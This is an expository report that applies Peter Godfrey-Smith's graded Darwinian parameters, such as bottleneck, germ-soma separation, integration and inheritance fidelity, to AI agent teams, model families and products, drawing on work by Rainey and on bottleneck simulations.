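# Grading collectives as reproducers: Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian parameters applied to AI agent teams, model families and products

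## The scheme: reproducers graded on several parameters

Evolution by natural selection needs things that reproduce. These are easy to identify in dogs or fruit flies, but many living things consist of smaller living things that also reproduce, and then it is often unclear whether the whole has reproduced or only its parts have. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposed grading such cases on several features of how they reproduce, instead of ruling each one in or out. His examples are mostly plants, animals and microbes, though he notes that the criteria for reproduction could apply to non-biological things. Candidates in the AI industry now include teams of AI agents (programs in which a language model acts on a task) launched from saved configurations, families of models derived from one base model, and products that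 keep their name while the model inside changes.

It can be hard to tell whether a collective has reproduced or only its members have. When a herd of buffalo grows and then splits, one could say that the herd has produced another herd, or only that buffalo have produced more buffalo. The second description sounds like common sense, but hardly anyone would apply the same reasoning to humans and say that the making of a new human is only cells reproducing and ending up in a certain arrangement.

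So anyone who treats the human and the herd differently has to say what the human has that the herd lacks. Everything biological has parts, so having parts can't be the difference. Godfrey-Smith reserves the word "collective" for things with at least some parts that can reproduce largely using their own resources, without the whole coordinating it. Both the herd and the human body are collectives in this sense.

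### What selection requires

Natural selection follows when the members of a population vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects that vary, and some of the variants affect how much their bearers reproduce, which biologists call a difference in fitness. *Individuals*, a later chapter by Godfrey-Smith, gives the example of two strains of bacteria sharing a dish, only one of which can tolerate a certain toxin. The tolerant bacteria divide more, their daughters are tolerant too, and they soon fill most of the dish.

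Natural selection for tolerance needs each of these conditions. If all the bacteria tolerated the toxin equally well, there would be nothing to select. If the daughters of tolerant bacteria were no more tolerant than the daughters of other bacteria, the advantage would disappear at every division. And if someone washed the toxin out, tolerance would still vary and be inherited, but it would no longer affect which bacteria reproduce.

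A set of things that meets the three conditions is a Darwinian population, and its members are Darwinian individuals. The members need not be organisms; Godfrey-Smith counts genes and chromosomes among the things that can form Darwinian populations. Abrantes points out in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* that the population comes first in this framework. To decide whether something is a Darwinian individual, one has to find the population it belongs to and see how that population behaves.

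The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the three conditions their best-known short form in 1970, but it does not cover every case. Suppose that all members of a population leave the same number of offspring, but some leave them sooner. The faster ones will become more common, but a summary based only on the number of offspring does not capture their advantage. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) works through several families of problem cases. For those that involve the ages of a population's members, he recommends reading the short summaries as idealizations. His 2009 book builds on this by treating such a summary as a description of a simple central case that other cases resemble to varying degrees.

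### Minimal, paradigm and marginal cases

The other problem with the three conditions is that they are easy to meet. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews that shares the book's title, give the example of the cells in a worker ant. When the cells divide, the daughter cells resemble the cell they came from. Mutations make them differ, and some of the differences affect how much a cell divides. All three conditions hold, so the cells form a Darwinian population, but selection among the cells of one ant can produce very little, and never anything like an eye.

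This is why the framework needs more than one category:

- A minimal case meets the three conditions, and nothing further follows from that. The ant's cells are a perfectly clear case of this kind.
- A paradigm case has, in addition, the features that allow selection to build complex adaptations over many generations.
- A marginal case meets the conditions only partly or weakly. It may be doubtful, for instance, whether the things in question reproduce at all.

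None of these labels is permanent. Kim Sterelny, the philosopher who wrote the second of the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, imagines a lineage of wolves whose packs are a very marginal Darwinian population at one time, a clear but minimal one at another, and a paradigm at a third. He thinks the approach takes pointless hair-splitting off the table, because nobody has to decide whether a pack has crossed some threshold and now counts as reproducing. One can ask how integrated the packs are, or how much a new pack resembles the old one, and whether those things are changing. (Whether such a graded answer is better than a verdict is a further question.)

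### The first diagram: populations

What, then, do paradigm cases have that the ant's cells lack? Godfrey-Smith answers with five parameters, each running from 0 to 1:

- **H**, fidelity of inheritance, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. At zero, selection can still favour some parents over others, but the next generation shows no trace of it.
- **V**, supply of variation, is how many differences there are for selection to work on.
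- **α**, competition for reproduction, is how far the success of one member reduces the prospects of the others.
- **C**, smoothness of the link from traits to fitness, is high when a small change in a trait brings only a small change in reproductive success.
- **S**, intrinsic dependence, is how far differences in reproduction come from what the reproducers are like in themselves and not from their surroundings. When S is very low, the members that do well are mostly the lucky ones.

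The paradigm cases score close to 1 on all five parameters. The printed diagram shows only H, C and S because a flat page has room for only three axes. Godfrey-Smith tells readers to assume, in most cases, that everything in the diagram scores high on the two parameters not shown.

Commentators consider some of the five parameters more settled than others. In his review, Sterelny calls the importance of V and H obvious but regards α as a placeholder for the many ways members of a species may or may not interact. His example is the possums on two hills in Canberra separated by a strip of city. They meet only occasionally, and it is hard to say whether they make up one population or two. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends α as a core attribute of populations that can undergo paradigmatic selection, but argues that α is not enough on its own.

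### The second diagram: collectives

The first diagram takes for granted that one can tell when reproduction has occurred. With the buffalo herd one can't, and a second diagram deals with that. It has three axes, all of which concern how a collective reproduces:

- **B**, bottleneck, is how far the link between one generation and the next narrows, at the extreme to a single cell.
- **G**, germ-soma separation, is how far reproduction of the whole is the business of only some of its parts. The name comes from animals, where eggs and sperm descend from "germ" cells and the rest of the body is "soma".
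- **I**, overall integration, is how far the parts divide labour, depend on one another and keep up a common boundary against what lies outside.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Biological Individuals* lists the coordinates of all eight cases in the diagram from the 2009 book:

| Case | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak grown from an acorn | 1 | ½ | 1 |
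| *Volvox carteri* (a colonial green alga) | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Aspen shoot grown from a shared root | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| *Gonium* (a simpler relative of *Volvox*) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Slime mould | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Sponge | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Buffalo herd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Humans score 1 on every parameter. Each of us starts from one fertilized egg, only a small proportion of our cells can naturally give rise to another human, and our organs cannot function without each other. An oak also starts from one cell and holds together as one plant, but it separates its reproductive parts from the rest far less strictly. Every branch reproduces sexually on its own, with its own pollen and ovules, and the cell lineages that produce them on two different branches may have separated hundreds of years ago.

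The aspen differs from the oak in its bottleneck. Hundreds of aspens that look like separate trees may all have grown from a single root system. A new trunk that comes up this way starts from a piece of root rather than one cell, though that piece is still much narrower than the tree that will grow from it. *Individuals* calls this a partial fresh start, which is why the aspen scores ½ for bottleneck.

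*Volvox carteri* is less integrated than an animal body, but its B and G are both at the maximum, because each colony grows from a single cell and its cells specialize, some in swimming and others in reproduction. The slime mould is close to the reverse of *Gonium*, with some reproductive specialization but no bottleneck. Its amoebae live separately in the soil until food runs short, then crawl together by the thousand into one slug-like body, where some of them become spores.

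A buffalo herd scores zero on every parameter. It splits into two large groups without first narrowing to one or a few animals. No special class of buffalo founds new herds. The animals live together, but they do not divide up the work of living as the parts of a body do.

The scheme answers the opening puzzle. The reductionist is right that the human and the herd are both collectives whose parts reproduce. They differ in how the whole is reproduced, and we can say in which respects and roughly by how much. There is also no natural place to draw a line between them. Six other cases lie between the herd and the human, and no single feature puts them in order. *Gonium*, for example, scores higher than the aspen on B but lower on both of the other axes.

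*Individuals* explains that the fractions stand for low, intermediate and high, so the oak's ½ on G is not a count of anything, and the aspen's equal score does not mean that the two trees are equally specialized. The biologist David Queller, the third reviewer in Dennett and colleagues, says of the first diagram that some people will find its variables hard or even impossible to measure, as Godfrey-Smith admits. Queller does not count this against the scheme. He would welcome measurements, but thinks the point of the scores is to give people something to think with. That seems the right way to read both diagrams. The scores can support the claim that an oak separates germ from soma less than a human does, but not that it does so half as much.

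Abrantes combines the two diagrams and counts eight dimensions. He wanted to place human cultural groups on all eight, but found that too much for one paper and used only a few. This report applies five parameters to AI collectives, taking B, G and I from the second diagram and H and S from the first. The second diagram alone is not enough because it omits H. That omission is safe for oaks and algae, which are known to inherit their traits reliably, but the same can't be assumed of a team of AI agents. V, α and C also matter for evolution, but they have more to do with a population and its circumstances than with how any one collective reproduces.

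### De-Darwinizing

The diagrams can also show movement. Our distant ancestors were single cells that lived and competed on their own. In some lineages the daughter cells stayed attached after dividing, and over a very long time a few of the resulting clumps became animals, which score high on B, G and I. The cells inside them moved in the opposite direction, and *Individuals* describes them as partly "de-Darwinized", meaning that they have lost some of the features that give rise to a significant Darwinian process.

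The cells of a human body still vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but less can now follow from this, largely because of the body's high scores. The body scores high on the bottleneck parameter because all its cells descend from one fertilized egg, so they start out alike and have only one lifetime to diverge. Godfrey-Smith makes a rough calculation of how much they differ. With about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA letter at each division, and about 6 × 10⁹ letters in the genome, a division introduces on average 1.8 changes. Two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago have 80 divisions between them, so they should differ at about 144 places, most of them in DNA that does not code for proteins. Our cells are therefore not genetically identical, but they score low on V in the first diagram because 144 letters in six billion is little variation.

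Germ-soma separation lowers a different score, S, for the cells. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours may leave many descendants in the liver, but they all die with the body. Only cells in the germ line can have descendants in the next generation, and whether a cell belongs to the germ line depends largely on where it was in the early embryo. A cell's long-run reproductive fate therefore depends mostly on location and hardly at all on what the cell is like, which means that S is low. A high score for the organism on one diagram causes a low score for its cells on the other.

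Whenever a new kind of collective becomes a paradigm case, Abrantes expects the population of wholes to move toward the paradigm corner and the population of parts to move away from it, usually becoming marginal. Competition among the parts is rarely suppressed completely. Body cells compete much less than their free-living ancestors did, except, as Dennett notes in his contribution to Dennett and colleagues, when they turn cancerous.

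## What counts as a parent and an offspring

Scoring a candidate on the five parameters requires first saying what descends from what. Fidelity of inheritance, for example, compares offspring with their parents, and intrinsic dependence concerns why some parents have more offspring than others. Descent is obvious in dogs but harder to establish in AI systems, because people constantly copy, edit, restart and replace them, often without recording which came from which.

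Godfrey-Smith starts from a view of reproduction close to common sense. A new individual comes into existence, one or more particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is of the same kind as they are, in a broad sense of "kind". The first condition excludes growth, in which no new individual appears. The second excludes new individuals that no particular earlier individuals brought about, since these have no parents. The third excludes a beaver building a dam, because the dam is not the same kind of thing as the beaver.

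"Kind" has to be broad because of organisms like ferns. A leafy fern sheds spores, and each spore can grow into a small, flat plant that looks nothing like its parent. That plant produces sex cells, which fuse and grow into a leafy fern again. A fern therefore looks like its grandparents and not its parents, yet ferns still evolve. Software often alternates similarly between a running program and the file that starts it.

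### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

*Individuals* distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a simple reproducer. It needs food and suitable conditions, but the machinery that makes the new cell is inside the old one. Humans and honey bee colonies are collective reproducers, which consist of simple reproducers or smaller collectives. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend entirely on machinery outside themselves. A virus has to enter a cell, which then copies the viral genes and makes the coats for new virus particles.

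The boundaries between these kinds are gradual. Our cells contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply on a partly separate schedule. A human cell is therefore mostly a simple reproducer and slightly a collective one.

AI models, like viruses, are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on outside machinery to be copied. A language model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the machinery is the computers and software that copy the file. Godfrey-Smith says he has never regarded scaffolded reproducers as less Darwinian than others, since HIV is one and is also a paradigm case. He says only that their ability to reproduce is fragile, because it depends on the scaffolding. He was replying to Queller, who had thought he ranked them lower and objected that cowbirds leave other species to raise their young but evolve no less than falcons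 do. AI models would stop multiplying if the data centres shut down, but as long as the data centres run, this dependence is no reason to give the models low scores.

The second diagram raises a harder problem, because Godfrey-Smith defines a collective as having parts that can reproduce largely by their own resources, and AI agents can't do that. A team of agents is a scaffolded whole with scaffolded parts. *Individuals* recommends bottleneck, germ-soma separation and integration for collectives and adds that they don't seem to help with the other two kinds of reproducer. Scoring an agent team on them therefore extends the scheme beyond its intended use, but this seems reasonable because teams raise the same puzzle as the buffalo herd. An operator can copy one agent without copying the team, just as a buffalo can calve without the herd splitting, so we still have to ask whether the team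 has reproduced or only its members have.

### Growth or reproduction

Botanists have argued for decades about plants that produce new plants through growth, such as strawberries and aspens that share one root system. A strawberry plant sends a runner along the ground, and a new plant with its own roots grows from it. The runner breaks easily, leaving the two plants physically separate. One could say that the strawberry has had an offspring, or that a single strawberry plant now has two parts.

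A comparison with trees makes the second answer look natural. The branches of an oak are all parts of one tree. An aspen grove has the same structure, except that the connections are underground. Strawberry runners are thinner than aspen roots but grow in much the same way. So if the oak is one individual, all the strawberry plants that have spread from one seedling are one individual too. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen extended this argument to dandelions, which make seeds without sex. He described a set of genetically identical dandelions as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk".

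This assumes the principle that a new individual has to be genetically new. Godfrey-Smith rejects that principle because it would mean that bacteria don't reproduce when they divide, unless they mutate. A toxin-tolerant strain that takes over a dish would only be growing, so one of the clearest examples of natural selection would no longer count as selection. Identical twins would also be two separate parts of one person.

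Godfrey-Smith suggests looking at what the process makes possible. If strawberry plants vary, differ in how many new plants they produce, and pass on their differences to them, then they can evolve by selection, even if someone prefers to call the process something less than reproduction. Likewise, a thousand identical copies of a model's weights still count as a thousand separate things of one type.

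The permissive view still requires that a parent be able to have more than one offspring. A butterfly doesn't count as the offspring of a caterpillar, even though many insects lose most of their cells in metamorphosis, because a caterpillar can't turn into two butterflies. *Individuals* points out that when a parent can have at most one successor, fitness can differ only if some parents have none, and then the population has to shrink. A population of a hundred that loses ten members every generation is gone after ten generations. Selection of that kind can't go on for long, so replacement differs from reproduction in an evolutionarily important way.

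### Passing on form without matter

When a bacterium divides, its daughters consist partly of its material. Copying a file from one disk to another transfers no material. Godfrey-Smith calls biological cases of this kind formal reproduction. A retrovirus such as HIV carries its genes as RNA. After infection, the cell's DNA comes to include a copy of the viral sequence. The cell later transcribes this copy back into RNA and makes new coats, so the new virus particle contains none of the old one's matter, apart from accidental recycling.

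Prions, the abnormally folded proteins that cause diseases such as mad cow disease, are a more extreme case. A prion can pass its shape to other proteins of the same type, but it does not create those proteins or determine the order of their building blocks. Godfrey-Smith thinks retroviruses clearly reproduce but finds prions very doubtful, since a prion seems to change something that was already there. Reproduction is hard to separate from transformation here, just as it is hard to separate from growth in the aspen.

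The philosopher Jim Griesemer would exclude all such cases. He defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". Offspring must begin as pieces of their parents, and they must develop before they can reproduce. By this definition, no AI system has ever reproduced. Griesemer was arguing against Richard Dawkins and David Hull, who describe evolution in terms of copying, a concept he found too formal and foreign to modern biology's emphasis on material processes.

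Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is important in much of life, and that formal reproducers exist only because other things reproduce materially. Viruses, for example, need cells, which reproduce by dividing. But retroviruses such as HIV reliably pass on small variations and evolve, so evolution by natural selection can't require material overlap. Viruses could be said to develop, but only by straining the word. This reply seems right for present purposes, because the question here is which things can evolve by selection. Griesemer may have described the most important way in which living things reproduce, but HIV shows that his conditions are too strict for deciding what can evolve.

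Dennett imagined a case even closer to the copying of software. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced. A computer program shuffles the two sequences as bodies do when making eggs and sperm, then combines the results into the genome of a possible child. A machine builds this genome out of DNA, a doctor puts it into a human egg, and Hal is born. Hal's genome was passed on entirely as text, possibly by satellite. Dennett thinks Hal is obviously the offspring of Herb and Alice, but that a child who had the same genes by coincidence would not be.

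Godfrey-Smith accepts that Hal is Herb and Alice's offspring, and adds that the woman who provided the egg is also a parent. He and Dennett disagree about why Hal counts as offspring. Dennett concludes that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith answers that the re-creation of structure in a new generation is what matters, and that a process is not informational in itself just because a computer can carry it out. A computer could also blend descriptions of Herb's and Alice's faces and build a robot with the result. When Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome in May 2010, Godfrey-Smith wrote to Dennett that this was little Hal, though with a formal parent and a material parent.

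Both philosophers accept Hal, which matters more for AI systems than their disagreement about information. So an AI system can have a parent even if only a description passes between them. But likeness alone is not enough. If two developers independently write identical instructions for an agent, neither agent descends from the other, for the same reason that the coincidental child is not Herb and Alice's. The servers a model runs on supply all the matter but are not its parents, because they are a different kind of thing.

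### Agent teams

An agent team is a group of running AI agents with assigned roles, launched together from a saved configuration. The configuration lists the agents, the model each one uses, their instructions and tools, and who passes work to whom. A small software team might have a planner, two programmers and a reviewer. A new team can arise in at least three ways, which differ in whether the team has a parent.

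The clearest case of reproduction is a fork, in which the operator copies a running team along with its memory and half-finished work. Godfrey-Smith counts fission, such as a bacterium dividing, as reproduction even though there is no continuing parent distinct from the offspring. A fork therefore counts even if it is impossible to say which team is the original.

A relaunch is less clear. Suppose an operator starts a team on Tuesday, shuts it down, and starts another from the same configuration on Wednesday. Tuesday's team did nothing to bring about Wednesday's, so the two are more like siblings than like parent and offspring. But if Tuesday's team rewrote part of the configuration, say by adding a rule for the reviewer after a mistake, then it influenced Wednesday's team through the configuration, much as a leafy fern leads to another leafy fern through a small flat plant. Relaunching therefore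 produces lineages of teams only if something a team does changes the configuration. Otherwise, the configurations may still form lineages of their own, because people copy and edit them.

The remaining way is to assemble a team from scratch, for instance when a program picks agents from a catalogue to suit a task. Each agent may have a long ancestry, but the team has no parent team, even if its members work together extremely well. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the tree. Sterelny raised this case because the combination looks like an adapted unit but hardly reproduces. Acacias produce young acacias and ants produce young ants, and the ants in a young tree would descend from the ants in its parent only by accident. Godfrey-Smith answers that selection on the trees and selection on the ants, each as part of the other's environment, together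 explain the combination. Good teamwork among AI agents therefore doesn't prove that selection has acted on teams, because developers may have improved each agent to work with agents of the other kinds.

Godfrey-Smith also imagines how the ants and acacias could begin to reproduce together. The ants would have to find and protect their own tree's seedlings, and part of the colony would move into a seedling once it was large enough. The equivalent for agents would be a program that staffs each new team with copies of agents from one successful older team instead of selecting them from the catalogue again.

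A team can count as a parent or an offspring even if its members have different origins. Growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years, and the cell layers in its shoots have separate ancestries. Godfrey-Smith notes that a cell in the outermost layer of a French vine is more closely related to the outermost cells of vines in New Zealand than to the cells right beneath it. Each cutting still includes all the layers. Similarly, a team's planner may run on one company's model and its programmers on another's, and a fork will copy the whole combination.

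### Model families

A model family is a base model together with the variants and successors derived from it. Developers usually make a variant by fine-tuning, which means copying the weights of an existing model and training the copy further, perhaps on medical texts. The original still exists, and the variant is a new model that gets most of its abilities from the original. This is formal reproduction with an easily identified parent. Developers can also merge the weights of several models into one, which gives the offspring several parents. This still counts as reproduction, just as it does when animals have two parents.

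Other cases are closer to the prion. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of the other model's behaviour without copying its weights. If the trained model already existed, it may be more accurate to say that the developer changed it than that the developer produced an offspring. A successor that a company trains from scratch is also a doubtful offspring. It may share the previous version's name and training method, and perhaps some training data which that version generated, but the engineers, not the old model, are responsible for most of the resemblance.

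In all of these cases, the offspring is a model. The family is the lineage the models belong to, and a lineage need not be a reproducer itself. When a model gives rise to a variant, its family gains a member, as a human family does when a child is born. A family could reproduce only if a whole branch split off and continued as a second family, for example because an outside group developed its own line of variants from one model.

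When a new group starts a model family from another family's model, one still has to ask what the new family inherits as a family. Its starting weights come from a single model, and the new group largely determines how many variants it has and who maintains them. Branching of this kind seems at best a marginal case of reproduction, whereas fine-tuning is a fairly clear one. Anyone who scores a model family should therefore state whether the reproducers are models or branches.

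### AI products

An AI product is a model with its instructions, tools and interface, offered and updated under one name. When the provider replaces the model, the product keeps its name but has different abilities. However large the change, this is closer to metamorphosis than to reproduction, because the old version has exactly one successor.

Attracting more customers usually isn't reproduction either, but growth of the same product. The provider may run the product in a million conversations at once, but these fail the strawberry test because a conversation that goes unusually well does not bring about more conversations that share its quirks. The product would have an offspring if the provider copied the whole bundle, sold the copy to law firms as a separate product, and then updated the two independently.

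A product can still improve a great deal without having offspring. Dennett compares differential persistence to the student body at his university, which keeps some characteristics and loses others as some students leave each year and others stay. He thinks it deserves more credit as a source of novelty. Godfrey-Smith had allowed that a group that persists can turn into another kind of group, but he considered this a weaker link to novelty than reproduction, and Dennett complains that he gave no reason. A fairly good reason is that when a successful variant multiplies, the next improvement can occur in any of its many copies, whereas a variant that only persists has to be improved in that one place. Engineers can make up for this by choosing the changes deliberately, but then their choices explain the product's progress better than selection does.

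### Rainey on persistence without descent

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has applied similar ideas to humans and AI together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argued that growing interdependence could eventually turn the two into one integrated individual that selection would act on as a whole. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks how this could happen when one partner has made the other.

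Most accounts of how new kinds of individual arise begin with separate lineages that join, as when one ancient microbe began living inside another. Rainey points out that a lineage can also generate a new component from within. In an extreme case, the transmissible facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as an animal's own cells but now spread from one devil to another and evolve as a separate population. Those tumours still harm their hosts, but in experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploit a group have come to serve as the cells that found new groups. Rainey calls it an autogenic transition when an internally generated component becomes part of what parents reliably pass to offspring, so that selection can act on the combination. He discusses three routes by which humans and AI might make such a transition.

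On one route, the AI persists without reproducing. Updates and retraining preserve its improvements, which resembles the old Lamarckian idea that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks that current large language models broadly fit it. Such systems could still affect which humans have children. In an extreme case, institutions might allow people to reproduce only together with a particular AI system. But only the humans would be reproducing, and the human-AI combination would remain mostly outside the Darwinian category.

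A different route starts with AI systems that have their own lineages and then form partnerships with humans. Selection could favour AI lineages that cooperate, but the partners' interests might also diverge, so the partnership would need a way to punish cheating or choose partners. Rainey concedes that with artefacts the boundary between evolution and design would stay blurred and it would be unclear what counts as reproduction.

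He considers inheritance within families the clearest candidate route to an autogenic transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that AI devices could reproduce simply by transferring algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. This would only require a stable social rule that each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, with no change to human DNA. Parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, though Rainey regards this as cultural transmission for now.

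Rainey's description of current systems is convincing for products updated in place. It is less convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, because these have many variants, some of which have variants of their own. He says current systems persist without "independent" reproduction. If independence means having one's own copying machinery, viruses lack it too, and so would the AI systems in his family example. If it means that humans don't decide which models are copied, current models do lack it, but that concerns the causes of reproductive success, and models can have parents and offspring even if engineers choose every descendant.

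### Businesses that copy themselves

Another suggestion in the same article comes closer to agent teams. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Rainey thinks AI could change this. If a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were encoded in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting and recruit new people around it. The second firm would then resemble the first in heritable ways. Competition might favour the firms that were best at producing descendants, and these firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system's routines.

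He also warns that humans, though they made AI, could end up like the mitochondria in a human-AI individual. In the merger that led to our cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that started the process will end up in control.

Schönfeldt's short abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, develops the business case by proposing organizations in which humans and AI agents work together like colleagues and which replicate as wholes. Copying an enterprise is expensive today because someone has to train the staff and transfer the structure. Copied agents could carry most of that knowledge, and the new organization would hire people only where it needed them. Schönfeldt expects that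 once the agents are good enough, such organizations will outcompete all-human ones, and their members will become more dependent on one another as a result. He labels these results preliminary. They come from theoretical analysis, not observation of any organization, and the replication mechanism extends his own unpublished project.

Both proposals require more than easy copying. Suppose a company's head office keeps a master version of its AI system and uses it to set up every new branch. The branches would be siblings, like the teams relaunched from an unchanged configuration, and a branch that found a better way of working would have no descendants to inherit it. For firms to form lineages, a branch would have to found further branches from its own version of the system, including whatever it had learned. Neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt describes an existing business that does this.

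## Bottleneck: how narrow the link between generations is

Blue whales and wheat plants both begin life as a single cell. Biologists have proposed several explanations for why organisms that benefit from a large body return to the smallest possible size in every generation. Small offspring travel more easily, for example, and sex involves the fusion of single cells. The scheme includes the bottleneck parameter, B, because a narrow link between generations also changes what selection can do to a whole and to its parts.

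### What a one-cell stage does

The cells of a body that grew from one egg start out alike, so they have little to compete over. If two cells carry the same genes, those genes are passed on whichever cell has descendants. In a body that started from several unlike cells, a lineage that took more than its share of resources could leave more descendants of its own type, even if this harmed the body.

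A one-cell stage also lets a mutation affect the whole body, since every cell inherits it. *Individuals* points out that growth has to start over after a bottleneck, so a small mutation at the start can have many effects later. Without such a stage, a mutation may never spread beyond one part. Growers propagate the grape Pinot meunier from cuttings, and the mutation that makes it smaller and earlier to ripen than its close relative Pinot noir is still confined to its outermost cell layer.

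But the wide link has also preserved the variety. Godfrey-Smith explains that a grapevine's pollen and ovules come from the second layer, so a seed would not inherit the mutation. A narrow link gives new mutations more effect, but it can break up a combination that already works.

Starting again matters because some changes are hard to make to a finished body. A grown oak can't rearrange its trunk, but an acorn with a changed gene can grow into a tree of a different shape. Starting again also helps distinguish reproduction from growth. Janzen's genetically identical dandelions each develop from a one-celled egg, so by this test they are separate offspring.

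### How founders divide up the variation

The effect on competition can be put in numbers. Take a large pool of cells in which a proportion p carries some variant, and give each cell a 1 if it has the variant and a 0 if it doesn't. The variance, a standard measure of how much the cells differ, is p(1 − p). Now let N cells, drawn at random, found each new group. On average, the variance divides as follows:

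- Between groups: p(1 − p)/N
- Within groups: p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)

The two parts always add up to p(1 − p). The bottleneck therefore leaves the expected total unchanged and only determines how much of it lies between groups. If half the cells carry the variant, the total is 0.25:

| Founders per group | Variance between groups | Variance within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
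| 10 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |

With one founder, every group consists entirely of carriers or entirely of non-carriers, so the groups differ as much as possible and selection has no variation to act on within them. With ten founders, about two thirds of the groups start with four, five or six carriers. Most groups are then much alike, and nearly all the variation is among the cells within each group.

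The share of the variance that lies between groups is 1/N, where N is the number of founders, whatever the value of p and however large the groups later grow. Cutting the number of founders from 1,000 to 100 raises the share from 0.1% to 1%, while cutting it from ten to one raises it from 10% to 100%. Ryan (2016) derives the same fraction in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction* and objects that Godfrey-Smith treats B as a matter of degree without discussing how uneven its effect is. An aspen shoot that grows from a piece of root has far too many founding cells for this mechanism to explain its score of ½.

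Ryan seems right about the mechanism, but the middle score can be justified in another way. In a passage Ryan quotes, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the absolute size of the link from its size relative to the adult. He thinks absolute size matters more for suppressing evolution among the parts, and relative size probably more for supplying new variation among the wholes. The aspen's ½ therefore reflects a partial fresh start and is little evidence of how alike its cells are.

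Wider links can also reduce variation within groups over many generations. If all N founders of each new group come from a single parent group, each generation multiplies the expected variance within groups by 1 − 1/N, as long as nothing adds new variation. With ten founders, less than half of the original variance is left after seven generations. With 100 founders, it takes about 69 generations to lose half, so mutation and competition have far more time to act.

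### A simulation with wider bottlenecks

*The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations* (Nitschke, Black and colleagues, 2023) simulates evolution with mutation and competition. Cells live in 100 separate patches, each with a limited stock of food. They differ only in how fast they grow, and about one division in a hundred produces a daughter that grows slightly faster or slower than its parent. The cells produce waste, which eventually kills them faster than they can divide.

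After a fixed time, cells from the old patches start a new set of patches. All the founders of a new patch come from the same old patch, and the more living cells an old patch has at that moment, the more likely it is to supply founders. Patches therefore have parents and offspring, and fuller patches tend to have more offspring.

When the interval between rounds is long, selection within patches and selection between patches favor different growth rates. Within a patch, fast-growing cells outnumber slow-growing ones. But a patch of fast growers uses up its food early, and many of its cells have died by the time the next patches are founded, so patches of slower growers are fuller at that point. With one founder per patch, selection between patches prevailed, and the average growth rate fell from 3.0 to about 1.5, the rate that gives the fullest patches.

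With two to five founders, the growth rate still fell, but more slowly. Different types competed from the start, and offspring patches resembled their parents less closely in size. With about 15 founders, the two kinds of selection almost cancelled out. With 20, selection within patches was stronger, and the growth rate kept rising.

That threshold is not general. When Nitschke and colleagues used 500 patches instead of 100, they found no such reversal at the bottleneck sizes they tested. With more patches, chance had less influence on which ones left offspring, so selection between patches was stronger. The number of competing groups can therefore matter, not just the number of founders.

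Occasional narrow links also had a surprisingly large effect. In one set of runs, most patches started from 20 cells and a few from only one. The average growth rate fell even when only five patches in 100 had a single founder. A slow-growing cell that founds a patch alone has no faster rivals there at first. The patch starts out uniform, and that uniformity can last for generations even if later links are wide.

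For simplicity, the model assumes that no cells move between established patches, that all patches reproduce at the same moment, and that almost no cells die early on. A patch with one founder therefore rarely fails by chance, and Nitschke and colleagues note that early deaths might favour larger founding groups. The simulation supports the general claim that wide links weaken selection on wholes, but it is not evidence that 15 is an important number for bacteria, let alone for AI agents.

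### A bottleneck that evolves

In that simulation, the researchers set the width of the bottleneck. In his thesis, Ryan examines whether selection on the parts could narrow it. His model has 200 collectives, each starting with 1,024 particles, which stand for cells or other parts. Each particle has two heritable traits: whether it cooperates or defects, and its preferred number of founders for the next collective, from 1 to 1,024.

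In the main case, the particles play a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always gives an individual a higher payoff, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. These payoffs determine how fast the particles multiply. Collectives that grow larger tend to have more offspring, and the preference of one randomly chosen particle sets the number of founders. The model then scales every new collective up to 1,024 particles, keeping the mix of types the same, so that a narrow bottleneck has no advantage or disadvantage merely from making the offspring small.

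Ryan started a typical run with only defectors and a preference for 128 founders per collective. Mutation occasionally produced cooperators and narrower preferences. The two traits spread together until a single particle founded each collective and nearly all particles cooperated. The sharpest change came between 64 and 32 founders. Ryan (2013) outlined an earlier version in *The evolution of a unicellular bottleneck in the life history*. It started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and the widest possible bottleneck, and it also evolved towards narrow bottlenecks and more cooperation.

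Cooperation and a preference for few founders help each other spread. With few founders, some collectives consist mostly of cooperators by chance. These collectives grow large and have many offspring, which inherit both traits. As the traits spread, Ryan measured a shift in selection from differences between particles to differences between collectives. Cooperators among other cooperators did better than defectors among defectors, so no particle had to sacrifice itself for a future whole.

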